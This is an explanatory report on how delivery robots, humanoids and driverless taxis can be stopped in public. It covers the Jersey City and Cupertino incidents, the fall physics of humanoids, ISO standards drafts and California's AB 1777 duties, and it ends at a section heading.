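### Collisions in Jersey City and Chicago

In October 2025, a robot made by Avride and delivering for Uber Eats collided with a cyclist in a bike lane in Jersey City, New Jersey. The cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. According to the state's Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center (NJDOT BPRC), the robot "appeared to immediately leave the scene before it was stopped by a bystander". NJ.com reported in May 2026 that the cyclist planned to sue.

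It is unclear how the bystander stopped the robot, or whether it was driving itself when it left. It may have continued its delivery because its software did not register a collision. Either way, a contact plate is of limited use on a robot that is driving away. Avride's robots in Jersey City can travel at 5 mph (8 km/h), so one could be 67 m away after 30 seconds. Stopping the robot after an injury keeps it at the scene, where people can identify its operator and the police can examine it.

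These robots weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg), so a bystander has a better chance of holding one back than with a heavier robot, and would have little chance with one near the 1,000-pound limit that some states allowed. Where the law doesn't require a stop button, a bystander's ability to stop a robot depends on its weight and on whether its sensors still work.

The same manufacturer supplies robots to Rakuten, which has run a delivery service in the Harumi area of Tokyo since November 2024. If Rakuten runs them under the notification system, as Japanese companies normally do with slow robots, the robots must have the stop button. According to the Center, the United States has no uniform policy on delivery robots and pavements. Hoboken, next to Jersey City, ran a trial in July and August 2026 with robots that surveyed its pavements. The city restricted the robots from storing personal information,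 but this condition concerns privacy rather than stopping.

CBS News reported in November 2025 that hundreds of Chicago residents had signed a petition to pause the city's robot delivery trial over safety concerns. The city's best-known delivery robot accident came later, on 22 March 2026, when a Serve Robotics robot hit a glass bus shelter in the West Town district and shattered a panel, scattering glass over the pavement. According to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1567*, the company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass. The company then changed how its robots operate near bus shelters and updated their software and hardware.

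A public button would probably not have saved the shelter, because a passer-by could hardly have pressed it in time. But the accident shows that standing in a robot's way does not reliably stop it.

### A wheelchair user at the kerb

Delivery robots are a particular concern for people who use wheelchairs, who need a passage at least three feet (91 cm) wide, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center. A wheelchair user can pass a robot of the maximum width allowed in Japan, 70 cm, only if the pavement is at least 161 cm wide. If the robot is 120 cm long, the maximum length, and stops sideways, the pavement must be at least 211 cm wide.

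Suppose a woman in a wheelchair is waiting at a kerb when a delivery robot approaches from the side. Its sensors fail to recognise the chair, and the robot pushes her against a signal post with its wheels still turning.

Under the Japanese rules, she or a passer-by can press the button, and the motor stops at once. She may be unable to reach it from her position, because the button must be easy to operate from the front and the rear, but the rule does not specify a height or require access from the sides. She may also be unable to stretch out her arm. A passer-by is more likely to reach it, and does not need a telephone or any knowledge of the company.

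But pressing the button does not free her. The robot may still be resting against the chair, and its brakes may make it hard to push away. The remote worker could reverse it, unless the button must first be reset on the spot. In that case, someone has to drag the robot back. The police have the power to move it, but they could take many minutes to arrive.

Under New Hampshire's rules, she may have no stop button. The robot may stop quickly if the remote worker is watching. Otherwise, somebody has to find the contact plate, read it and call while the robot keeps pushing against her. A passer-by could pull away a robot like those in Jersey City much sooner, but might not be able to move a heavier one.

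Suppose instead that the robot has already stopped on the dropped kerb while she is crossing the road towards it. She can't get onto the pavement, and the traffic lights are about to change. The Japanese button wouldn't help because the robot isn't moving, and pressing it could prevent the remote worker from driving the robot out of her way. She needs someone who can move the robot, so a telephone number would help more, provided that she can read it from the road and someone answers immediately.

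In Japan, the remote worker may notice her on the monitor, or she may be able to call out through the robot's microphone. If neither works, she has to reach the worker through the police, who have the number. In New Hampshire, she can use the plate to call the worker directly, but even a quick call may take longer than the lights allow. A robot that shares the pavement with wheelchair users should therefore have both a stop button and a direct line to the remote worker.

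### What false stops cost

Pranks are the main objection to a public button, but nobody appears to have published a count of them in Japan. *活動報告* (ロボットデリバリー協会, 2026), the Robot Delivery Association's presentation to the council, shows that the association had certified robots from nine companies by May 2026 but was still preparing a system for collecting accident reports. The association wants companies to report accidents within 24 hours and plans to gather information on near misses. A prank that only delays a delivery might not appear in either set of reports.

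Panasonic told the council in May 2026 that nobody had needed to press a stop button during its recent trial in Fujisawa. The trial used a robot faster than the pavement rules allow, and safety staff along the route carried wireless stop buttons. The result only covers whether staff needed to intervene over a short period, so it is weak evidence about how strangers treat a button over several years.

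Rakuten's service had ten robots working 11 hours a day at the end of February 2026, or 6,600 robot-minutes a day. If each false press put one robot out of action for 20 minutes, three presses a day would take up about 0.9 per cent of that time. If the remote worker also had to intervene each time, and that worker's other three robots each waited five minutes, the loss would rise to about 1.6 per cent. A company could tolerate this, but 30 presses a day would be a serious problem.

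Stopping a delivery robot on a road crossing is more worrying than delaying a meal. If a 1 km route includes five crossings of 12 m each, the robot spends 6 per cent of the distance on the road. About one in 17 presses of the stop button would then leave it in front of traffic if people pressed at random points along the route, though pranksters may not choose at random.

The Japanese police treat a robot stranded on a crossing as a danger. Officers may order the remote worker to get it across or bring it back. If a robot gets stuck on a wide road or a railway crossing and endangers people, the public safety commission may instruct the company to take corrective measures, and can suspend the service in the meantime. The Shimane police must first consider, among other things, whether the company was at fault and could have prevented the problem. A company that can show a stranger pressed the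 stop button would have a reasonable defence, especially if it had staff ready to recover the robot.

Theft is a weaker objection to a stop button. Customers typically enter a passcode to open the compartment, so stopping the robot does not give anyone access to the food. Somebody could stop a small robot and carry it off, but a thief who can lift 25 kg could probably take it without pressing the button.

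These drawbacks would justify improving the design before removing the button. The robot could immediately send its location to the remote worker when somebody presses the button. The company could station staff near busy crossings and put a short label beside the button explaining when to use it. The Japanese requirements include a button that people can see and reach, but someone who has never heard of the rule may still hesitate to press it.

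The legal requirement may also apply to fewer robots as they become faster, because the class that must have a stop button excludes robots that can exceed 6 km/h. Panasonic's test robot travelled at up to 9 km/h on the road and counted as an ordinary car under the Road Traffic Act. Panasonic kept the stop button anyway and added the wireless ones. PwCコンサルティング suggests using the rules for mopeds, electric scooters or very small cars as a starting point for regulating faster delivery robots. Unless lawmakers add a stop button requirement to those rules, companies could legally leave the button off faster robots, which need more room to stop.

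## The dancing robot that restaurant staff struggled to stop

In early 2026, three employees of a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, had to hold on to a dancing humanoid robot while one of them apparently searched her phone for a way to turn it off. They struggled even though employees who work beside a robot every day should find it easier to stop than a stranger on the pavement would. Diners at Haidilao, a Chinese hot-pot chain, cook in hot broth at the table, so a robot swinging its arms there could scald someone as well as break plates.

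The main evidence is a two-minute video by a user called @Meooow. According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, it shows the robot waving its arms and kicking its legs while customers laugh and film. The robot gets too close to a table, and its hands slap the top, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggles to pull it away. Two more join her, but the robot keeps marching on the spot while they hold it. Staff eventually deactivate it, and it freezes in the middle of a dance move.

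Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, adds that all three employees had to duck repeatedly to avoid the robot's hands. Nobody reported an injury, and an employee said the damage amounted to a few spilled sauces. Landymore, in *Restaurant Re-Deploys Robot After Dishware-Smashing Freakout*, writes that the struggle lasted several minutes, whereas Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot continued for another minute after it hit the table. The shorter figure is more accurate, unless the video leaves something out.

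### Two explanations and an uncertain date

An employee called the incident human error and told the Mercury News, a local newspaper, that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", according to the Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* (2026). Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The company said that staff had moved the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the limited space affected its movements.

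Both explanations can be true, since the wrong button would explain why the dance was so energetic and the guest's request why it took place beside a table. Neither explains why three people needed about a minute to stop it. Haidilao's claim that the robot was not out of control is fair if it means that the robot was performing a programmed routine, but not if control means that somebody can stop the robot promptly, which is what matters to a diner at that table.

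The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated text of OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) describes the physical struggle as a sign of "a malfunction or failure to control the AI system". The struggle implies a failure of control but not a malfunction, because staff who cannot find the stop control will have to grab a robot whether or not its software is working properly.

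Reports also differ on the date. Hoodline's *San Jose Hot Pot Chaos as Dancing Robot Loses It* (2026) places the incident on a Tuesday and embeds a social media post from Tuesday 17 March. Ngo, writing on 18 March and citing the Mercury News, dates it to "a few weeks ago". The earlier date is more likely, because the Mercury News had spoken to an employee, and Hoodline may have mistaken the day the clip spread for the day of the incident. Hoodline also places the incident in San Jose, the larger city next door.

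### What the robot's manual offers a worker

The American Bazaar reports that the robot "appears to be" an X2, a small humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot. The employee described a robot that waves, shakes hands, gives high-fives and makes a heart shape. The X2 can do all of these, but so can other humanoids. The video does not confirm the model, or show whether the robot had an emergency stop or whether the staff knew of one. An NBC commentator said there had to be a kill switch, but seems to have been assuming this about robots in general.

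If the robot was an X2, it did have one. The 2025 manual from AgiBot documents two ways to trigger an emergency stop:

- On the handheld remote, a PlayStation 5-type game controller, the worker presses L1, R1 and Create at the same time.
- In the phone app, the worker taps a button at the upper left and then confirms the command.

Either way, the joints lose their force and the robot collapses, so AgiBot tells users to save the function for emergencies. The manual describes no emergency stop button on the robot's body. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, quotes a viewer who asked why there was no "big red power off button on its back". The X2 does have a power button on the battery on its back, but turning the robot off takes a short press followed by a press of about five seconds, which is hard to do while the robot is dancing.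 Another AgiBot model, the G2, has an emergency stop button that AgiBot tells users to check before use.

KTVU describes the robot as freezing rather than collapsing, which suggests that the staff did not use the X2's emergency stop. Pressing L2 and X puts the X2 in another mode, in which it stands with its joints locked in place, and this would look much like freezing. The staff may have found that command, or the app may have ended the routine in some other way. The freeze is only weak evidence, though, because the three people holding the robot could have kept it upright after an emergency stop.

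The manual is also relevant to Haidilao's explanation. AgiBot tells users to avoid cramped or crowded places and to keep everyone at least 1 m from the robot, although another page gives the distance as 50 cm. AgiBot's online guide has 1 m in both places. A robot close enough to slap a table is too close by either figure. The manual describes no protective stop that would end a dance when a person or a table comes within reach, so staff have to keep the space clear.

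### Six steps to a stop

A worker has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the robot, find the control, reach it, trigger it and confirm that the robot has stopped. The type of control does little to help a worker notice the problem. A wild dance looks like part of the show, and in Cupertino the customers were laughing and the robot displayed a cheerful expression throughout. The X2's screen can show a "warning" face, but the manual lists it among the expressions that an operator selects in the app, so it doesn't help an operator who has not yet noticed the problem.

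Deciding whether to press the emergency stop is harder when stopping the robot can do damage. An X2 weighs about 35 kg, and pressing its emergency stop makes it fall to the floor, possibly against a table or a guest. With customers filming her, the worker has to judge whether flying chopsticks are an emergency. ISO 13850 is meant to spare people this kind of deliberation.

After that, the three types of control fail in different places:

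| Step | Button on the body | Handheld remote | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | A costume may hide it | A colleague may have it, or it may be in a drawer | The worker has to find the app and then the right screen |
| Reach | The worker has to get past the moving arms | Works from a distance, if the worker has it with her | Works from a distance, if the phone is connected to the robot |
| Trigger | One press | Three buttons at once on the X2, and a low battery may block the command | A tap and a confirmation on the X2 |
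| Confirm | The worker is close enough to see and feel the robot stop | The worker has to look up from the remote | The worker has to look up from the screen |

The remote is the quickest of the three for someone who is holding it and has practised. For anyone else, the X2's button combination is nearly impossible to guess, and it resembles the commands for ordinary gestures. For example, pressing Create, L1 and triangle makes the robot wave its left arm, while pressing Create, L1 and R1 makes it collapse. The remote runs for about five hours on a charge, so a restaurant that leaves it on all day has to recharge it between lunch and dinner. If the remote loses its connection, it switches itself off, and the worker has to press its centre button to reconnect.

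The app adds steps when staff need to stop the robot quickly. Suppose the robot swings its arms once a second. If a worker has the remote in her hand and reacts within two seconds, the robot swings its arms two more times. If she has to take out her phone, unlock it, open the app, wait for a connection and confirm the stop, she could easily need 20 seconds, which allows 20 more swings.

AgiBot's app asks for confirmation before an emergency stop, which keeps a stray tap from dropping the robot. But it also asks for confirmation before playing a stored performance, so starting a dance and stopping it in an emergency take about the same effort. The delay is harmless before a dance, but it prolongs the danger in an emergency. A better design would let one tap bring the robot to a stable standing position, and still ask for confirmation before the command that makes it collapse.

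AgiBot ranks commands from the remote above those from the app, and both above voice commands. The manual lists no exception for an emergency stop sent from the app. Shouting at the robot probably would not help either, because the X2's listed voice commands include reciting a poem and scratching its head, but not stopping. In the software version the manual covers, the robot can also pick up speech only through a separate microphone.

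A button on the body needs no battery, pairing or password, and it is the only one of the three that a diner could use. According to Rainbow Robotics, pressing the button on the four-legged RBQ makes the joints resist movement and stop responding to commands, and the robot may sink to the ground. But to press a button on a humanoid's body, a person has to come close to a robot that may be swinging its arms.

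A robot for public performances should therefore have both a stop button and a remote. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* describes a robot that comes with both. It advises users to keep the stop within reach during all first tests and to check that it works before driving the robot. In a restaurant, one employee could hold the remote for the whole dance and have no other task. The button would be a backup in case that person looked away.

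### Why grabbing the robot adds risk

AgiBot prohibits people from intervening by hand in the X2's movements while it is running. Pulling the robot away from the table put three people inside the space that the employees should have been clearing. It probably also kept some dishes from breaking, and the employees may not have had a better idea at the time.

Standing behind the X2 offers limited protection, because its waist can turn more than 180 degrees in one direction and swing its arms towards a person there. Fingers can also get caught in its moving joints. AgiBot lists a peak joint torque of 120 newton-metres and an arm reach of 0.437 m for the standard model. If a shoulder could produce the full torque, an outstretched arm could push with about 275 newtons, roughly the weight of 28 kg. A fast-moving arm can hit with more force than it can push. AgiBot doesn't say which joint the torque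 figure applies to, and the legs carry most of the load, so the shoulders may well be weaker.

When the X2 is standing or walking under active control, it also resists disturbances such as a pull and moves to recover its balance. An employee who drags it backwards is working against the motors that keep it upright, and it may take a sudden step when she lets go. This could explain why three adults had such trouble with a machine only 1.31 m tall.

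If someone triggers the emergency stop while others are holding the robot, its full weight may drop onto them, or they may lower it gently if they are ready. AgiBot asks operators to support the X2 by its rear handle during some planned shutdowns, but then the robot is not dancing and everyone knows what will happen next. In a dining room, it would be safer to move the guests away first and let one person work the controls. Anyone who has to hold the robot should know when the power is about to go off.

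### Finding out how long a stop takes

The Cupertino video shows that a robot can keep moving among diners for about a minute while several employees try to stop it. One video can't show how often this happens. Thousands of performances may have ended without trouble, and a dance that an employee stopped within two seconds would not have gone viral.

The video also leaves at least three possible causes for the delay. The robot may have had no quick stop, which would call for a new design. The employees may not have known about the stop, which would call for training. Or the remote may have been in another room, which would call for a rule about who carries it. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts in Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) states as fact that an employee repeatedly tried to shut the robot off through an app, while Landymore writes only that she was "possibly" trying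 to disable it. A short interview with her would do more to explain the delay than watching the clip again.

In the opinion column *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran argues that turning a robot off has to be "obvious, immediate, and practiced". A restaurant could test this before opening time by having the robot run a slow routine in an empty area, with a frame to catch it, and asking each employee without warning to stop it. The useful measurements are how long each person takes to find the control and to trigger it, and how many give up or grab the robot.

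Even if 20 employees all stopped the robot within five seconds, the true failure rate among similar employees could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Crowds, noise and hot broth would probably slow employees down. The robot in Cupertino has gone back to work near the restaurant's entrance, where it greets customers and gives them high-fives.

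## Humanoid robots that fall when their power is cut

If the dancing robot in Cupertino was an AgiBot X2, its emergency stop would have made it fall onto the restaurant floor. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, which engineers call actively controlled stability. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the robot can fall and injure someone.

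### How far and how fast a humanoid falls

A hypothetical humanoid robot weighs 68 kg, is 1.8 m tall and has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. Current models are similar, averaging 66 kg and 1.63 m according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). The report presents the findings of a study group at IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards.

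The energy that gravity can release as the robot goes down is:

energy = mass × gravity × height = 68 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 600 J

A 25 kg delivery robot at 8 km/h, like those in Jersey City, has about 62 J of kinetic energy, roughly a tenth of the 600 J in the humanoid's fall. A person underneath the humanoid would not absorb all 600 J, because the humanoid's centre of mass comes to rest above the floor, and the floor and the robot's frame take some of the impact.

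The time it takes to fall comes from treating the robot as an inverted pendulum. This assumes that all the mass sits at one point, the body stays straight, the ankles turn freely and the feet don't slip. If θ is the angle by which the robot leans, its angular acceleration is:

θ″ = (gravity / height) × sin θ

The further the robot leans, the faster its fall speeds up. If it is standing still and leaning by 3° when the power goes off, it falls as follows:

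| Lean from vertical | Time since the power cut |
|---|---|
| 10° | 0.57 s |
| 30° | 0.91 s |
| 60° | 1.12 s |
| 90° (on the floor) | 1.26 s |

Spreading the mass evenly along the body raises the total to about 1.45 seconds. If the robot is walking at 1 m/s when its feet stop, it reaches the floor in about 0.65 seconds.

A bystander gets little warning because nearly half the duration of the fall passes before the robot leans by 10°. Someone who notices the lean at that point and takes half a second to react has about 0.2 seconds left to move. The robot's head hits the floor at 7 to 8 m/s (26 to 30 km/h).

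If all of a humanoid's joints go limp, its knees fold and it lands closer to its feet than a stiff pole would. The pendulum therefore gives the outer limit of the danger zone, a circle around the robot with a radius equal to its height. AgiBot's recommended distance of 1 m is too short by this measure, because the X2 is 1.31 m tall. Anyone who presses a stop button on a humanoid's body is also well inside the circle.

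### The gap in the standards

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to end a danger without creating another. Prather and Keller's study group found that specialised robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stays upright without power. "Brakes on, power off" is a conventional safe state for a robot arm, but the group concludes that designers of humanoids have to assume that even a locked pose is unstable. They can reduce the risk of a fall and assess the remaining risk, but they cannot remove it entirely.

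ISO is writing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, to fill a gap in existing standards. According to ISO's proposal, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings.

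ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, so a fully remote-driven humanoid would be outside its scope even in a factory.

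By June 2026, ISO had opened a consultation on the committee draft, an early stage. In September, TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that the committee was still reviewing the draft and that 89 member countries would then vote.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body Association for Advancing Automation (A3), expects the standard to be published around May 2028. She called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

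None of this would cover a humanoid in a restaurant or a shop. ISO refers makers of those robots to ISO 13482, but the study group found that this standard only requires them to minimise mechanical instability and uses stability tests taken from wheelchair testing. ISO also has a technical report on mobile robots in public areas, ISO 4448-1, which includes legged robots and introduces a "shy distance", the minimum gap a robot should try to keep from untrained and inattentive bystanders. The report is a framework to help governments write regulations, so it does not oblige manufacturers to design a safer stop.

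### What the standard's authors have said about stopping

ISO's public summary contains no rules on stopping, but Franklin told a conference in Seoul that the standard has to address falls after a loss of power. Tech Briefs (2025) names her as one of three leaders of the American delegation, with Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics and Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics.

Vicentini also co-wrote the study group's chapter on stability, which gives the most detailed public account of what a humanoid might do when a person comes close. The robot could put both feet on the ground and stop stepping. It should stand so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power or somebody pressed the emergency stop.

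The chapter also gives an example of a keep-clear zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the robot's direction of travel. The example is explicitly an illustration, not a recommended rule. For a robot of average height, the circle would be 3.3 m across and cover 8.3 m². A warehouse can set aside that much space, but a restaurant with tables on both sides of an aisle usually can't.

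The study group notes that existing limits on how hard a robot may touch a person apply to robot arms in planned collaboration with people, and generally do not cover accidental contact with a bystander. Nobody yet knows what limits would suit a humanoid.

### Ways to stop without a sudden fall

A manufacturer has several alternatives to an immediate power cut, each of which depends on some part of the robot still working:

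| Way of stopping | What must still work | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still and keep balancing | Power, balance sensors, controller and leg motors | Loss of any of these, or too hard a shove |
| Stand still with locked joints | Brakes | A modest push, or a power cut in mid-step |
| Sit or kneel, then cut the power | Everything needed for balancing, until the robot is down | A computer crash, a failed leg motor or an obstacle underneath |
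| Fall in a controlled way | Enough sensing and motor power to curl up or turn within about a second | Sudden loss of all power, or people on every side |
| Use a wide wheeled base | Brakes on the wheels | Stairs, kerbs, steep slopes or a heavy load held too far out |

Brakes can hold the joints locked without electricity, but this can prevent a fall only if the robot is already standing still. Even then, if the hypothetical robot's feet extend 12.5 cm in front of its centre of mass, a steady push of about 64 newtons (roughly the weight of 6.5 kg) at a height of 1.3 m would tip it over its toes. Somebody leaning on it could push that hard. If the joints lock while the robot is moving faster than about 0.4 m/s, well below walking pace, its momentum alone can carry it over.

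Sitting or kneeling before the power goes off is a category 1 stop. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.4 m reduces the energy a fall could release from about 600 J to 270 J, and a robot resting firmly on the floor is unlikely to fall. The robot has to get down first, which is impossible if a child or a box is underneath.

A small backup supply could let the robot sit down after its main battery fails. A descent that drew 1,000 watts for two seconds would use 2,000 J, about 4 per cent of the energy in a 15 watt-hour phone battery, although the backup would have to deliver it much faster than a phone battery can. Prather and Keller give an example scale of stop behaviour that runs from level 0, an immediate power cut, to level 4, where a component failure or power loss never endangers anyone nearby. They include a backup supply of this kind as an addition to level 3.

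A controlled fall is useful once the robot has lost its balance, for example after slipping on spilled soup. At level 2, the robot curls up, whatever is around it, to cover its dangerous surfaces and take up less space. This shortens its reach but does not protect a toddler standing right beside it. At level 3, the robot first checks its surroundings and then plans a movement to a safe state, which takes more computing when it has the least time.

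A robot can reach level 4 by always standing so that it would fall away from people if it collapsed. It then needs no working motor at the moment of failure, but it must already have located everyone nearby. In a crowd, there may be no empty side to fall towards.

A wide wheeled base avoids most of these problems because the robot stays upright when it is off. A robot that balances on two wheels can still fall when its power is cut. Wheels cannot climb stairs, which is one of the main reasons for giving a robot legs, but robots rarely need to climb stairs in a restaurant or station hall with a flat floor.

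Makers also lack agreed ways to test these designs. The study group found no published standard test method specifically for humanoids. It suggests a fall test in which testers knock the robot off balance and measure the impact forces and the robot's final pose. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of those studies concerned physical safety, including control systems that can cope with hardware failures and falls.

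### Agility's robot that sits down

Agility Robotics, an American company, describes the history of the emergency stop on its humanoid robot, Digit, in *Built for the Real World*. The third generation's only functional safety measure was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. Losing communication with the controller should have brought Digit to a safe stop, but it made the robot fall.

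Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also works when communication is lost. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this lets Digit stop without falling. Agility also gave customers' staff a handheld control. The company still did not consider this enough to guarantee people's safety, and every Digit it has deployed has worked behind physical barriers.

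Agility unveiled its new model, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company aims for "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot works in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without a fence. The term does not cover a person and the robot handling the same object together.

When Digit 5 detects somebody at a distance, it moves aside or stands still to let them pass. If the person comes very close, it may bend its legs and sit. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told reporters that the response depends on the exact kind of human presence the robot detects. TecnoAndroid reports that the company wants to replace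 an abrupt shutdown and restart with a range of smaller responses.

Having the robot sit down before anything has gone wrong is better than dealing with the fall after a fault. Sitting down is a protective stop, so even a person who knows nothing about the robot can trigger it by walking up to the robot.

The method works only if the robot detects the person early enough. Digit 5 is about 1.8 m tall, the same height as the hypothetical robot. If it took two seconds to sit down, a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s would cover 2.8 m in that time. The robot would have to start sitting when the person was 4.6 m away to be down before they came within 1.8 m, where it could fall on them. Someone who came round a corner 3 m away and kept walking would be that close in less than a second.

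Agility has disclosed little about how the robot detects people. Velagapudi would say only that it uses several kinds of vision-based sensors. The detection system runs on a computer from the chip company NVIDIA, and the two companies plan to check the software and AI components in NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before a third party certifies them, according to NVIDIA. Until that certification, the safety case rests mainly on Agility's own claims.

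Industrial customers with trained staff can expect early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, before ISO expects to publish its standard. Agility Robotics acknowledges that serving the public at a counter, in a grocery shop or in a home would need far more advanced technology and stronger evidence of safety.

### When the controller is the part that failed

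Every graceful way of getting a two-legged robot down after a fault requires something to keep controlling the robot, and that may be the part that has failed.

If a fault in a humanoid's balance software makes the robot flail, someone may press the emergency stop. A category 1 stop that relies on the same software may make the robot flail on its way down, or may not bring it down at all. A category 0 stop doesn't need the software and suits a robot arm with a faulty controller, but it makes a humanoid fall, possibly onto someone nearby.

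A separate safety computer helps, particularly if it is much simpler than the main one. Agility's can intervene when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. But the designers must also decide which computer keeps the robot balanced while it sits down, and Agility does not explain what happens if the main one has crashed. A full backup would need its own balance software, sensors and power supply. Even then, both systems could make the same error on a wet floor, and neither could do the work of a broken knee motor.

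Another partial solution is to give the robot two seconds to sit down, after which a simple circuit cuts the power regardless of what the software is doing. If 95 of 100 emergency stops had causes unrelated to balance, such as a sleeve caught in the robot's hand, an immediate power cut could produce 100 falls, while a controlled stop with a time limit might produce about five. In those five cases, people would face a faulty robot for up to two more seconds before it fell. This trade-off seems worthwhile unless the robot is already striking or crushing someone, because the delay could then make the injury much worse.

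Engineers usually rate a safety system by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. This suits a relay or a sensor that wears out at random, but it fits balancing robots badly. Prather and Keller's group points out that such a robot can fall with every component working, because the floor is slippery or the load is awkward. The group proposes measuring how often the whole behaviour succeeds, much as developers of automated cars examine situations their systems cannot handle.

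Controlled descents need a high success rate. Even if 999 out of 1,000 succeed, a company with 20 humanoids that each sit down ten times a day will have a fall about every five days. The company could keep people out of the way in a warehouse, but a restaurant would need a much higher success rate or a robot on wheels. For work among the public on level floors, a wheeled base is the better choice because its safe state does not depend on the controller.

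### The safety engineer's suit against Figure AI

The study group notes that, without a dedicated standard, the manufacturer alone must prove that a humanoid is safe enough. Its safety staff therefore matter a great deal. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid company Figure AI, alleges that the company dismissed him for doing his job.

Gruendel sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and had rejected several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

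Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* that Gruendel prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, and that he claims the company "gutted" the plan in the same month it closed a large funding round.

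The suit reportedly also claims that Figure dropped its plan to certify the robots' emergency stop. Thubron's account of the complaint does not include this allegation, so it needs more caution than the others. If the claim is true, customers had to rely on the company's word that the button worked. Certification alone would not show that a person beside the robot is safe, because a certified stop can cut the power as designed and still let the robot fall.

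Figure denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court. He is seeking a jury trial and damages, including punitive damages. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early October 2026, so his allegations remain unproven.

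## Driverless taxis and emergency crews in California

A driverless car is easier to stop safely than a humanoid because it stays upright when its power goes off. But a stopped car can block a street, and people cannot lift it out of the way. On 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, stationary taxis from Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo held up an ambulance and fire crews.

Since 1 July 2026, California has given emergency officials the right to tell a driverless taxi company to stop or move a car. Police officers and firefighters can sometimes drive the car away themselves, but bystanders have no right to do any of this.

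### The duties in AB 1777

California enacted the law, Assembly Bill 1777, in September 2024. The text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) delays the emergency duties until 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then added these duties to its own rules, announced on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 as planned.

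| What the company must provide or do | Time limit | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| A staffed emergency phone line | Answer within 30 seconds | Emergency officials, including dispatchers |
| A two-way voice link on the car | Reach a remote worker within 30 seconds | Emergency officials near the car |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | Send the instruction within 2 minutes | Emergency officials |
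| Access to the manual override, if the car has one | None | Police and firefighters |
| Forward a notice of noncompliance to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority | Police officers, who issue the notice |

The phone line must be open whenever one of the company's cars is on a public road. Whoever answers must know what the cars are doing, and must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The voice link works inside and outside the car, according to a California State Assembly release (2024). Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice link and override requirements.

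These time limits apply only to the start of a response. A company that answers in 20 seconds has met the limit even if its car blocks the street for another half-hour. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that when an area is ordered cleared, cars inside it must leave and no others may enter, but the two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction. During the drafting, commenters objected that the proposed wording went further than the statute, and the DMV changed its definition to match the statute.

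The fire crew needs an empty street, but the law sets no deadline for driverless cars to leave. A deadline would be hard to meet when a car is boxed in by traffic. Local officials should also register early, because a company has 30 business days to give them what they need to start sending these orders. A town that first asks during a wildfire could wait six weeks.

The override duty applies only to cars that someone at the scene can move. A taxi built without a steering wheel or pedals may have no manual override, which leaves a crew dependent on the remote worker. The statute also reserves the override for law enforcement and firefighters. An ambulance crew can use the phone line and the voice link, but has no express right to use the manual controls of a car in its way.

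### How a firefighter stops and moves a Waymo car

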